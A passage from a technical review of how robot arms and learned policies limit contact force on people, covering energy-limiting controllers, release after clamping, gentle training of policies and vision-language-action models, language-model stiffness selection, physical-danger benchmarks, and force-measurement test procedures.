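where $K_0$ is the normal stiffness, $E_{\lim}$ the energy limit and $n$ the number of joints. The settings $\beta$ and $\alpha$ determine where and how sharply the arm softens. The controller also adds damping when the arm moves too fast.

Unlike a kinetic-energy filter, this controller reduces steady force. The hardware test used a normal stiffness of 5 N·m/rad and a limit of 0.15 joules. If an obstacle holds one joint a full radian from its target, the formula gives a torque of about 0.45 N·m instead of 5 N·m. The push half a metre from the axis is then 0.9 N instead of 10 N. The stored energy would be about 0.22 joules, which is above the limit, so the formula enforces the limit only roughly.

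When a person pushed the arm of a TALOS humanoid, the arm's energy stayed below 0.15 joules, compared with a peak of 0.17 joules under fixed stiffness. The softer arm yielded more than twice as far but took 4.3 seconds to return instead of 1.5. Saqib and colleagues note that the method needs an accurate arm model, may reduce the load the arm can carry, and does not limit pressure. The method needs no cameras or force sensors, so it suits a robot with poor sensing better than the distance barrier does.

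### Clamping and release after a stop

When a robot presses on a person's trapped hand without moving, its kinetic energy is zero, so a kinetic-energy filter does not intervene. In the string test, the arm could pull with 50 N indefinitely while its energy stayed far below the limit. Steady clamping therefore needs a separate limit, either on motor torque or on the gap between the robot's hand and its target.

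The limits on impact and steady force have to be set together, because the motors add to the force of an impact. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a gap of at most 2 cm, the motors push with up to 20 N. A 4 kg arm can then move at 0.21 m/s and still keep the peak force on a trapped hand within 140 N. With a 5 cm gap, the arm would have to slow to 0.14 m/s to stay within the same limit.

Stopping the robot does not necessarily release a trapped person. Suppose the arm has compressed a hand by 2 mm. If the hand's stiffness is 75 N/mm, the contact force is 150 N. If brakes then lock the joints, nearly all of that force remains even though the motors are off. If the controller instead holds the arm at its current position with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the tissue pushes the arm back until only about 2 N remains, ignoring friction. At 20,000 N/m, about 32 N remains. Saqib and colleagues similarly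 object to treating a stop as the only safe response, because a person clamped against a wall may have no way to escape afterwards.

Actively moving the arm away is more reliable, but the arm has to move far enough. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* compares reactions on a robot whose platform is supported by several jointed legs. In a zero-gravity mode, the motors only support the robot's weight, so a person can push it aside. This mode ended collisions 40 ms sooner than retraction but did not fully release a clamped body part. A dedicated opening movement did fully release it, but depended on neural networks that recognised clamping with 80% accuracy and identified the correct leg with 90% accuracy.

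A brief drop in force can also be mistaken for a release. In one clamping test in *SafePR* (2025), the force fell almost to zero after about 100 ms and then rose again, and the clamping lasted 300 ms in all. A person could not count on pulling a hand out during that gap. Yet all 72 collision and clamping tests stayed within the ISO force limits, so a robot can meet the limits without reliably freeing the person.

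The reaction should therefore continue until the estimated force has stayed near zero for a set time and the gap is wide enough for the trapped body part. Retracing the arm's recent path is usually the safest way back because that space was just empty, but the speed and force limits should still apply in case someone has stepped into it. The policy should remain disconnected until a person restarts it.

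## Training and instructing a policy to touch gently

Because a filter's corrections can spoil the robot's task, developers also try to make the policy itself gentle, so it rarely commands too much force. Some train it using simulated contact forces or penalise unsafe behaviour. Others give it force readings or use a language model to set the arm's stiffness.

### A force threshold that the policy can see

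Lu and colleagues trained their hugging humanoid in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. The policy has to follow a recorded human movement while yielding to anyone in the way. To define yielding, the researchers wrote a small reference model for each hand, elbow and shoulder:

$$M\ddot x = f_{\text{drive}} + f_{\text{contact}}$$

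Here $M$ is a virtual mass of 0.1 kg, $f_{\text{drive}}$ is the pull of a virtual spring and damper towards the recorded movement, and $f_{\text{contact}}$ is the force from a person or object. The pull has a cap:

$$f_{\text{drive}} \;\leftarrow\; \min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert f_{\text{drive}} \rVert}\right) f_{\text{drive}}$$

The cap limits the pull to the threshold $\tau_{\text{safe}}$, however far someone holds the hand from its target. Training rewarded the policy when the simulated robot's motion matched the reference model's.

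Every five seconds, the training program drew a new force threshold between 5 and 15 N and gave it to the policy as an input. One policy therefore covers the whole range, so an operator can choose a low threshold for handling a balloon and a higher one for helping someone stand up. The contact forces came from simulated springs. Some springs were anchored where the robot first touched something, and others pulled its arms towards postures from recordings of people, as if someone were moving the arms.

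The finished policy uses no touch or force sensors. During training, a "teacher" policy was given the true contact forces, and a "student" policy learned to imitate it using only the information available on the real robot. That information includes the threshold, the target movement, recent joint angles and the policy's own last three commands. A joint that lags behind its commands has probably met resistance, so these inputs contain some information about force.

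Lu and colleagues compared the gentle policy with two others on a Unitree G1, one trained without outside forces and one trained with pushes of up to 30 N on its hands. When a person pushed the robot's wrist with a handheld force gauge, the peak force was 24.6 N for the policy trained without pushes and 51.1 N for the one trained with them. The gentle policy yielded at around its chosen threshold. Exposure to force during training does not by itself make a policy gentle, because a policy rewarded for holding its position learns to push back.

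The threshold is a target, and the real robot sometimes exceeded it by 1 to 3 N, or up to 60% of a 5 N threshold. In training, the penalty for excessive force began only 10 N above the threshold. The threshold also applies to each part of the arm separately, so two hands, two elbows and two shoulders at 10 N each could press with 60 N in total.

Hard impacts are a larger gap in the training. The simulated springs had a stiffness of at most 250 N/m, while the ISO collision model assigns a human hand a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. The policy was trained on being pushed and pulled, but not on hitting a hand against a table. Lu and colleagues note that the springs do not reproduce friction or the behaviour of human tissue, and that more precise force control may need touch sensors.

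They justify the 15 N maximum by pressure as well as force. On a contact area of 0.25 cm², 15 N produces 60 N/cm², which is well below the ISO limits for the trunk. But it is above 40 N/cm², the pressure by which three quarters of the abdomen results in the Magdeburg control group had reached the pain threshold. A real hug has a contact area of about 16 cm², so the pressure would be only about 1 N/cm², half that of a child's strong hug.

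### Rewarding light contact

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies picking a small object, such as a screw, from a person's open palm, where contact is hard to avoid. The policy takes as input the gripper's position and velocity and the hand's position, and outputs a small step in three dimensions. In simulation, where the hand is a flat 0.5 kg plate, the reward depends on contact force.

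The published reward has separate formulas for contacts below and above the 50 N limit, but both simplify to the same expression:

$$r_{\text{safety}} = 50 - F_N$$

where $F_N$ is the force on the palm in newtons. Nothing special happens at 50 N. The policy also earns 500 points for reaching the object, and the final version counts the safety term twice. If the smaller terms for smooth and careful movement are ignored, a contact at 10 N earns 580 points and one at 100 N still earns 400. The total becomes negative only above 300 N. This reward teaches the policy that gentler is better, but not that 50 N is a limit.

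It still worked well on average. A policy rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded 50 N in 52% of simulated episodes. Adding the force term cut this to 13%, and the final version, which also discouraged jerky steps and large steps near the hand, exceeded the limit in 0.2%. Doubling the weight of the force term without those additions made the robot too cautious. The final policy completed the task in 87% of episodes. Two standard methods for training under constraints completed it in 33% and 56%, although the better one had the same rate of violations as the final policy.

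Mulkana and colleagues acknowledge that the policy alone cannot guarantee safety. In simulations with random variation in its actions, it occasionally produced late bursts of speed. For the real robot, they added a shield that scales down any velocity at which the gripper would carry more than 0.30 joules of kinetic energy. They write that this keeps the force below 50 N, but they chose the energy limit empirically, and the spring model does not support that claim.

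With their mass of 0.93 kg, 0.30 joules permits a speed of 0.80 m/s. At that speed, the model predicts a peak of about 133 N on a free hand and 212 N on a trapped one. To stay within 50 N, the gripper would have to slow to 0.30 m/s for a free hand and 0.19 m/s for a trapped one. The mass is probably also too low, since it has to represent the arm as well as the gripper.

In 360 real-world trials, a UR3e arm took five kinds of object from the palms of 12 people. The force perpendicular to the palm stayed below 10 N in every trial and below 7 N in 95% of them. Under the spring model, 10 N on a free hand corresponds to an impact at 0.06 m/s. The shield permits a speed 13 times as high, so it cannot explain the low forces. The slow approach that the policy learned is a more likely cause, which is good evidence for this kind of training.

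However, the participants may have helped, since they had been asked to act cautiously and some moved their hands to complete the pick-up. In a separate test of 30 reaches, only half ended within 1 cm of the goal, and the average vertical error was 4.2 cm. The wrist sensor took a reading every 4 ms, about as long as a free hand takes to reach peak force, so it could have missed short peaks. Every trial on the real robot used the shield, so the experiment does not directly separate the effects of training and shielding.

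### Policies that take in force

Three vision-language-action models from 2026 receive force or touch readings as they work. All three need hardware that many robots lack.

| Model | Sensor it needs | Average success | Comparison | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForceVLA2 | Six-axis force/torque sensor at the wrist | 66% | 31% for a strong model without force input | 20 for each of five tasks |
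| TaF-VLA | Camera-based tactile sensors on the gripper | 64.8% | 37.1% for the same base model without touch | 15 for each of seven tasks |
| FR-VLA | Force/torque sensing built into the arm | 58.3% | 37.5% for the best of four other models | 20 for each of six task stages |

*ForceVLA2* (Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues, 2026) changes the policy's output as well as its input. The model predicts both a movement and a contact force, and the robot's controller follows both, so the policy does not have to set the force by choosing a position. The researchers collected 1,000 demonstrations of pressing, wiping, searching and assembly with a remote control that let the operator feel the contact.

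The benefit was clearest when something changed during contact. When the researchers suddenly lowered the base under a bottle that the robot was about to press, ForceVLA2 adjusted and completed the press, while the other models followed slowly and lost stable contact. When the researchers turned a vase during wiping, the other models continued along their old path and often overloaded the arm. But simply adding force readings to an existing model did not help. Its success rate was 17% with them and 18% without.

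When a policy outputs a force, software can easily cap it before it reaches the controller. The model itself has no such limit. It learns the forces that demonstrators used on bottles and whiteboards, and could output the same force if a hand were in the way.

In *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built TaF-VLA around camera-based fingertip sensors. A purpose-built machine pressed identical shapes into a tactile sensor and a force sensor at the same time, collecting more than 10 million paired readings. A network trained on these readings learned to encode the tactile images so that contacts with similar forces have similar codes. TaF-VLA picked up chocolates in 93% of trials, compared with 73% using vision alone. It also lifted a weight with tweezers in a third of trials, while vision alone never succeeded.

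Huang and colleagues also tested a version that converted the images into newtons before passing them to the policy. On two sensors that were not in the training data, its average success over four tasks was 30% and 23%, compared with 60% and 53% for the version with abstract codes. The codes work better for the task, but a safety limit on force needs newtons, and the estimates in newtons failed when the sensor changed. A worn or replaced fingertip would therefore need recalibration before a safety function could use its force estimates. The researchers add that their model replans too slowly for sudden force spikes, such as when a knife cuts through jelly.

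*FR-VLA* (2026) instead addresses when a policy should rely on force readings. The model infers from the camera images and the instruction whether the robot is in free motion, approaching or in contact, and raises or lowers the influence of the force readings accordingly. The robot jammed twice while plugging in a network cable, and both times it pulled back and tried again instead of pushing harder. Without this weighting of the force readings, average success fell from 58.3% to 35%.

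The mechanism suits planned contact better than accidental contact. If someone reaches into the arm's path during what looks like free motion, the model may be giving force readings less weight just when they matter. The model identified the phase correctly in 81 to 94% of cases, depending on the task, and most errors came near the beginning and end of contact. Nobody has tested how it reacts to an unexpected touch from a person.

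Other developers use force or touch sensors only in training, so that the finished robot does not need them. FD-VLA, for example, predicts a force signal from images. *FR-VLA* cites HapticVLA as another example.

None of these experiments measured force on a person. They counted completed tasks, and a robot can complete a task while pressing too hard. In a survey of robotic hands, Pei similarly concludes that task completion is not enough to show that a robot behaved correctly physically.

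### Constrained training and what its cost counts

Developers can also keep the task reward separate from safety and give each kind of unsafe behaviour its own budget. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes this set-up as a constrained Markov decision process. In symbols, training looks for policy parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t^{(j)}\Big] \le d_j \quad \text{for each } j$$

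Here $r_t$ is the task reward at step $t$, $c_t^{(j)}$ is the cost of the $j$-th kind of unsafe behaviour, $d_j$ is the budget for that cost, $\gamma$ is a factor slightly below one that makes later steps count less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many episodes. A common method is to subtract each cost, multiplied by an adjustable weight, from the reward. Each weight rises while the average cost is over budget and falls while it is under.

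The best-known result is from *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose training cut the cumulative cost of safety violations by 83.58% compared with FLaRe, the strongest earlier method, and raised task success by 3.85%. The robot moved through simulated homes to find and fetch objects. The project page lists the hazards as corners, blind spots, collections of fragile objects, critical points and dangerous equipment.

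The cost therefore counted unsafe events around furniture and objects and did not measure force on a person. A policy could cut this cost by five sixths and still press just as hard on someone's hand. The method could in principle also constrain force, but the simulator would then need to model contact with a human body realistically.

Even with the right cost function, the constraint limits only an average. If the limit is an average peak force of 10 N, a policy could meet it with 999 contacts at 9 N and one at 1,009 N. *VLSA* (2025) makes a related objection, that training of this kind treats safety as a soft objective and has no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot is running.

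*ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to reduce the problem during training. It estimates from camera images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. If the robot can, the policy trains on the task. Near unsafe states, the policy trains on recovery instead of trading reward against cost. Across five benchmarks, this cut the safety cost by a further 57% on average compared with *SafeVLA* and raised the success rate by 0.13. A vision-language model produced the safety scores for training by grading scenes against a rubric. Such a model can recognise a knife near a hand, but not how hard the robot is pressing. *SafeDojo* (2026) has a similar limitation because it trains against collision risks that a video model predicts.

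*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) shows that policies with high success rates can still break safety rules often. It checks simulated episodes against a set of rules, including limits on excessive contact, disturbed objects and contact between parts of the robot. Fifteen policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks broke a rule in 18 to 28% of episodes. In kitchen tasks, 38 to 56% of successful runs contained a violation. These percentages cover all kinds of violation, so they don't show how many episodes involved too much force. The benchmark also scores how severe the worst violation was, which suits a contact limit better than an average cost does.

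### A language model that sets the stiffness

A language model is trained on text about things like eggs, wine glasses and sore shoulders, so it might be able to specify how hard a robot should push. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea by leaving the movements to an existing vision-language-action model and using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to set the arm's stiffness.

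The system works at three speeds. About once a second, GPT-4o-mini receives two camera images, the task description and the current force readings. It decides whether the robot is moving freely, approaching, in contact or retreating, and then proposes a stiffness for each of three directions. About three times a second, the vision-language-action model issues a chunk of movements. An impedance controller runs 1,000 times a second and applies the stiffness after a correction:

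$$K = \alpha\,K_{\text{VLM}}, \qquad 0.2 \le \alpha \le 1$$

where $K_{\text{VLM}}$ is the language model's proposal. The factor $\alpha$ falls when the measured force exceeds a threshold. This correction happens in the fast controller, so the arm can soften without waiting for the language model.

The researchers tested three vision-language-action models on eight simulated tasks, such as inserting a peg, opening a drawer and putting a mug in a microwave. An episode ended in failure if the force exceeded 30 N in three consecutive readings. Average success under this rule rose from 9.86% to 17.29%, and results improved in seven of the eight tasks. The best single result rose from 54% to 76%.

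The relative gain is large, but the robot still failed in more than four out of five attempts. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the language model, because the new system replaced position control with soft control and added a correction based on measured force as well as the language model's choices. The article reports no comparison with a fixed, low stiffness, which would have separated these effects. GPT-4o-mini is old and small by the standards of late 2026, so a current model might choose better.

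On a real Franka arm, the system pushed a 3 kg box and wiped a whiteboard. It sensibly set a lower stiffness for wiping (400 to 600 N/m) than for pushing (800 to 1,000 N/m), and the force in the published recordings stayed within the limit. Zhang and colleagues do not report the number of trials or the success rate for either task, and nobody touched the robot during these tests.

The researchers chose the 30 N limit as a typical safe interaction force, to prevent damage to objects and the robot. It is not an injury limit for any part of the body. It is lower than every force limit in the ISO table, but it does not depend on contact area. If an edge touches less than about 0.27 cm² of skin, 30 N would exceed the pressure limit for the jaw. The rule also allows two readings of any size if the third is below 30 N, so a short impact may not count. If the check applies to each axis separately,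 as the description suggests, 29 N on all three axes would pass with a total force of 50 N.

The correction factor does not cap the force either. Even with the factor at its minimum of 0.2, a proposed stiffness of 1,000 N/m would produce 60 N if the target were 30 cm behind a person's arm. The language model is also instructed to choose the highest stiffness for free motion, when an unexpected collision with a person is most likely.

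A robot without a force/torque sensor could not run the system as published, because both the language model and the fast correction use the sensor's readings. Joint torque estimates might replace those readings on some arms, though such estimates contain errors. Without any force signal, the language model could still choose a stiffness from images, but the robot would lose the fast correction that protects against a bad choice.

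A language model can reasonably choose the stiffness within a range that is safe at both ends. If the controller also limits the distance between the target and the hand, even the worst choice has a known maximum force. A mistake by the language model would then spoil the task without putting anybody at risk.

### Tests of physical judgement

The best evidence on how well language models understand physical danger comes from Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced the first version, with questions about images and written scenarios, some drawn from hospital injury reports. The score was the share of answers that matched people's judgement of what was safe.

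*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) makes the tests harder with ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a rule about the robot's own limits. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth that came from a grandmother's pill case. The model has to name the likely injury, rate its severity and judge whether a proposed action would reduce the risk.

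| Task | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury from a text | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Recognise whether a risk is severe | 88.7% correct, average of the same three |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% correct for the best model |
| Rate the severity after the action | 66% correct for the best model |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | Off by 0.75 s on average for the best model |
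| Point only to objects that a stated rule allows | Rule broken in 38.6 to 75% of cases |

The leading models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. They recognised danger well in writing but less well in video, where accuracy was 40 points lower for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude. Smaller, faster versions, which are easier to run on a robot, usually did worse. These models are more than a year old and their successors are much stronger in many other areas, so the scores are more useful for identifying weak points than for judging current performance.

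The models did worst on rules about the robot's own body. In one example, the gripper was described as a simple clamp that could not lift anything that would rotate out of its grasp, but all the major models pointed to an unsafe place to hold the object. Extra training on only 200 examples gave a Gemini-based robotics model the lowest rate of broken rules, which suggests that much of the problem was a lack of relevant training.

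Language models are less likely to become fast enough to help with impacts, because the force on a trapped hand peaks within about 12 milliseconds. They are more useful for avoiding dangerous situations, such as handing hot coffee to a child.

ASIMOV-2.0 has no question types about how many newtons of force a contact should involve. Its rules cover payload, joint torque, gripper size, workspace, temperature, fragile objects and similar matters. Jindal and colleagues cite ISO/TS 15066 as a source of inspiration, but a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20 kg" concerns the robot's payload rather than how much force a person's hand can bear. A model could therefore score perfectly and still output 100 N as the force for steadying a frail person's wrist.

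Among these studies, the stiffness experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to testing force judgement, but it scored completed tasks rather than the numbers the model produced. A direct test would not be hard to build. Examiners could show the model a gripper near a named body part, describe the person and the contact surface, and ask for a maximum force and a stiffness. For healthy adults, they could compare the answers with the volunteer studies. No accepted answers exist for children and frail people, so the most useful measure in those cases might be whether the model's output states that the limits are unknown.

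Google combines the model's semantic judgement with separate low-level safety systems. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the model reasons about safety before acting and triggers these systems when needed, for example to avoid collisions. For contact force, the systems also need to work when the model fails to trigger them.

### What gentle training adds to a hard limit

The main argument for gentle training is that a filter works best when it seldom has to correct the policy. In Römer and colleagues' experiment with coloured blocks, a filter that steered the arm away from a person nearly halved the policy's success. A policy that already approaches people slowly would trigger fewer such corrections. In the simulated handovers by Mulkana and colleagues, an untrained approach would have needed correction to stay within 50 N in about half of all episodes, compared with about one in 500 for the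 trained one.

Training can also teach a robot to fit its arms to a person's shape in a hug, or to pull back a jammed plug and try again. A filter can weaken the hug, but it cannot produce either behavior. This matters a great deal in care work, because a robot that just stops whenever the force rises would be little help to someone halfway out of a chair.

A better average does not guarantee that any single contact stays within the limit. At a violation rate of 0.2%, a robot that took 200 objects a day from people's hands would exceed its limit about once every two and a half days. That rate also comes from simulated hands in positions like those in training. It could be very different with a sleeve, a child's smaller palm or a person who suddenly grabs the gripper. Showing statistically that a rare failure is rare enough also takes far more trials than any of these studies ran.

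This objection rules out relying on the policy to enforce a contact limit, because a policy may fail to follow a threshold it receives as an input. The cap beneath the policy therefore has to hold even if the training achieved nothing. Training is still useful because a developer with a rough policy faces constant pressure to loosen the cap so that the robot can finish its work, whereas a gentle policy can often do the same work under a strict cap.

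The policy and the filter also need to work together. Mulkana and colleagues added their shield only after training, and they attribute part of the robot's poor accuracy to the shield suppressing small corrections near the target. A policy trained with the shield in place could have learned to work within it. Once the robot is in use, the developer can log how often the filter intervenes. If it intervenes much more often after a software update, the new policy is probably rougher, even if nobody has been hurt and the success rate has gone up.

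## Measuring contact force on the finished robot

Calculated contact forces can be far too low, so an engineer has to measure the actual forces by driving the finished robot into an instrument. *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 10218-2:2025 requires this physical measurement and allows simulation only for finding places to measure.

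Engineers measure contact force with a pressure-force measurement device (PFMD), which stands in for a body part. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) gives the test method for collaborative robots in professional use. It excludes consumer and medical robots, although engineers may use its methods for them where appropriate. It does not cover friction or shearing, so a robot that washes someone's arm needs other tests too. It also does not explain how to identify contact hazards, so engineers must do that in the risk assessment.

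### How the instrument imitates a body part

A PFMD has a rubber pad on a plate, a spring behind the plate and a force sensor behind the spring. A pressure-sensitive film covers the pad. When the robot hits the pad, the pad and spring give way roughly as flesh would, while the sensor records the total force and the film records how concentrated that force is.

DGUV specifies a spring and pad for each of twelve body regions, and the table shows six of them. Shore A is a hardness scale for rubber, on which higher numbers mean harder rubber.

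| Body region | Spring (N/mm) | Pad hardness (Shore A) | Pad thickness (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 150 | 70 | 7 |
| Hand and fingers | 75 | 70 | 7 |
| Forearm and wrist | 40 | 70 | 7 |
| Chest | 25 | 70 | 7 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| Abdomen | 10 | 10 | 21 |

Using the wrong pad can change whether a robot passes or fails. Meixner's *HRC proven safety*, a presentation by a maker of these instruments, gives an example in which the peak pressure was 230 N/cm² without a pad and 73 N/cm² with one. The clamping limit for the back of the hand lies between these two values.

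The spring's importance is less clear. DGUV found that changing the spring made little difference to the measured force, and it allows engineers to use the 75 N/mm spring for every body region if the robot cannot reach the head or neck. The spring model predicts a larger effect, because peak force on a fixed instrument rises with the square root of stiffness. Testing an abdomen with the hand's spring would therefore give a reading about 2.7 times too high. That error is on the cautious side, but IFA's *Development and evaluation of a metrological concept for collaborative robots* warns that relying on the hardest springs leads to poor safety settings, which could even put more load on people than the limits allow.

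IFA also found that some of the existing combinations imitate the body poorly. Volunteers' forearm muscles had a typical stiffness of 21 N/mm, about half that of the spring in the DGUV table. IFA proposed five standard combinations, from 10 to 150 N/mm, and accepted an error of up to 25%. If a 25% error is in the stiffness, it changes the peak force by about 12%.

Two instruments with the same settings can also disagree. Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont (2022) hit three commercial models with a pendulum in *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*. Their peak force readings differed by about 5% on average and by up to 10%. One model had a heavy moving part of about 1.5 kg, which made it overshoot by 10 to 25% in fast tests on a motorised bench. Soft pads increased the disagreement, partly because one manufacturer used foam where the others used rubber.

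Hartmann and colleagues cite experiments in which a standard PFMD made the opposite error, underestimating the peak force of impacts shorter than about 10 milliseconds. They also report errors of up to 10% in pressure films, which can bulge under a curved tool or reach the top of their range.

### From a list of contacts to a verdict

ISO/PAS 5672 covers the instrument, the measurement, the analysis and the report. A free protocol, COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021), from an EU project on robot safety, describes a similar test for clamping in more detail. Together with DGUV's instructions, it gives this procedure:

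1. List every contact that the risk assessment considers possible. Each combination of tool, load, posture and speed needs its own test.
2. Choose the body part for each contact, and write down its force and pressure limits.
3. Fit the matching spring and pad. Fix the instrument square to the robot's motion, on a support at least 20 times as stiff as the stiffest spring.
4. Warm the robot up for an hour, with its final software, tools and safety settings. Switch off any protective feature that has no safety rating.
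5. Start the arm far enough away to reach full speed, and run it into the instrument three times.
6. Record the force at least 1,000 times a second. Remove frequencies above 100 Hz with a low-pass filter, and subtract whatever the sensor reads before contact.
7. Take the highest force in the first half-second as the transient peak and the highest force after that as the sustained force. Read the highest pressure from the film.

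The robot fails if any of the three runs exceeds any limit.

Suppose the metal edge of a gripper clamps the back of someone's hand against a bench. The engineer fits the 75 N/mm spring and the hard, thin pad, and gets these readings, invented for illustration:

| Quantity | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient peak (N) | 205 | 214 | 221 | 280 |
| Sustained force (N) | 96 | 98 | 101 | 140 |
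| Highest pressure (N/cm²) | 228 | 241 | 236 | 190 |

The gripper meets the force limits but exceeds a pressure limit. This type of film records the highest pressure but not when it occurred, so COVR uses that value for both the impact and the clamping that follows. The measured 241 N/cm² is below the impact limit of 380 but above the clamping limit of 190. The force roughly halved after the impact, so the pressure probably did too, and a sensor that records pressure over time might show that the gripper passes. Without one, the engineer has to slow the robot or change the edge. DGUV suggests reducing the force and speed settings first, then adding padding or a larger contact surface if needed.

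Both force readings would still pass if a second instrument read 10% higher, but a sustained force of 132 N would fail because that instrument would show 145 N.

Real readings can scatter far more than these. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a robot hit a certified instrument 60 times at 0.4 m/s, and the force averaged 98 ± 44 N. The researchers attribute the spread to small differences in alignment and in the timing of the stop command. If 44 N is the standard deviation and the readings follow a bell curve, about one in six hits exceeded the 140 N limit, and a set of three hits would all stay within it more than half the time. The researchers had added foam to the instrument, and they estimate that the average would have been 117 N without it.

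A fixed instrument imitates a trapped body part. For one that can recoil, ISO/PAS 5672 offers a movable measuring unit, or a fixed one with a conversion. COVR has a companion protocol, COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021). Under the spring model, the conversion is

$$F_{\text{free}} = F_{\text{fixed}}\,\sqrt{\frac{m_H}{m_H + m_R}}$$

with $m_H$ and $m_R$ again the effective masses of the body part and the robot. For a 0.6 kg hand and a 4 kg robot, the factor is 0.36, so a fixed reading of 400 N becomes 144 N.

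Overestimating the robot's mass makes the converted force too low, although the same error is cautious when calculating a speed limit. The same 400 N converts to 125 N if the Franka arm's mass is estimated at 5.5 kg, and to 166 N if it is estimated at 2.9 kg. Hartmann and colleagues add that the conversion corrects only for inertia, and that nobody has tested it thoroughly on oblique impacts with sharp edges.

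### Why a learned policy is harder to test

With a fixed program, an engineer can move the arm slowly to the point where clamping is most likely, place the instrument there and run the program again. A learned policy has no such fixed point, because its path and load can change from one run to the next.

The instrument can change the robot's behaviour. A PFMD looks like a metal box with a rubber pad, and the policy's training data may not have included one. The robot might stop, steer around the box or try to pick it up. Its contact with the box, gentle or hard, is therefore weak evidence of how it would touch a person. A glove or sleeve over the instrument would make it look more like a person but would also add padding, so the engineer would have to measure how much the cover lowers the reading.

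If the policy has learned to slow down near people, that behavior is a protective feature without a safety rating. COVR's rule about unrated features therefore largely determines how to treat the policy in a pass-or-fail test. Hartmann and colleagues note that AI-based collision avoidance cannot yet guarantee the performance level that industrial safety functions need, so the force test should show what happens when the policy fails to detect the person.

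COVR also requires a new test after any change to the robot's program. Taken literally, this means repeating the measurements every time the developer retrains the policy. A developer who has tested the hardware and safety filter at their limits can argue that those force readings remain valid as long as neither changes. But the developer still needs to recheck the contact list, because a retrained policy may reach into new places or pick up new tools.

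### Choosing the test points

The most general test bypasses the policy. The engineer sends commands directly to the safety filter and drives the arm into the instrument at the highest speed the filter permits, with the heaviest load and in the posture with the highest effective mass. The commanded position should be as far ahead of the hand as the controller allows, so that the motors push as hard as they can. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* describes a similar test, in which the robot follows a set path into the instrument at normal or worst-case speed. If a robot has no safety function that limits its contact energy, COVR requires a test at the robot's maximum speed, even if the task never needs that speed.

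A pass at these limits applies to any policy that runs above the same filter, provided the engineer has found the worst case. Finding it may take more than one run, because a heavy bottle may produce the highest force and a fork the highest pressure. The worst case also depends on position. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) reports impact tests on two collaborative arms in which the force depended on height as well as on speed and horizontal position. Testing 12 positions at three heights with two tools, three times each, takes 216 impacts. The researchers fitted a function to their measurements to predict the force elsewhere, but an engineer still has to measure the points where the prediction is close to a limit.

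Bypassing the policy also tests contacts that the policy might never produce. If the robot fails at a speed it rarely uses, the developer has to lower the filter's limit, which slows the robot everywhere.

A search in simulation can find contacts that the engineer has not thought of. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) describes such a search, in which simulated people act as the robot's adversaries. The same idea could work for a robot running a learned policy. A program would vary the person's movements, the objects and the lighting, keep the variations that led to hard contact, and try similar ones. It could run thousands of collisions without wearing out a robot.

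But the search can find only hazards that the simulator includes. If the simulated gripper has no sharp edge, no run will reveal high pressure from one. Simulated camera images also differ from real ones, so the policy may behave differently on the real robot. A search that finds nothing dangerous is therefore much weaker evidence than one that finds a hazard. The engineer has to use the real robot to measure the contacts that the search finds.

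Replaying logged motions avoids the problem with camera images. The engineer records the robot's commands during normal work and picks out the moments with the highest speed, effective mass or gap between hand and target. The robot then repeats those commands with the instrument in the way and the policy disconnected, so the instrument's appearance can't change the motion. The test therefore uses motions the policy produced, with real loads.

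A replay is most realistic at the start of a contact, because a large vision-language-action model would often continue with its earlier commands during the impact. After that, the real policy might retreat or push harder, but the replay does not react to the contact. To test sustained force, the engineer should hold the target at the furthest point the controller allows. Logs also omit situations the robot has not yet encountered, such as a child reaching into the gripper.

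The direct test is the best basis for a pass-or-fail verdict because it does not depend on how the policy behaves. Simulation and logs are useful for finding tools, postures and places that the engineer missed.

Some contacts are hard to measure with any of these methods because the instrument doesn't fit. COVR suggests testing another point where the robot has a similar speed and posture, or slowing the robot until a person can easily avoid the contact. Neither helps much when a gripper's jaws could pinch a finger, because the pinch can happen only in the narrow space between them.

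### A simulated person in a bathing test

*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) describes a simulated test in which a robot helps to bathe someone. The simulated person lies on a nursing bed and has a rigid skeleton, soft tissue that deforms and joints that move when the robot pushes. The seven tasks are touching and scrubbing the forearm, upper arm and abdomen, and pushing the forearm. Each method attempted every task from 20 starting positions, making 140 runs per method.

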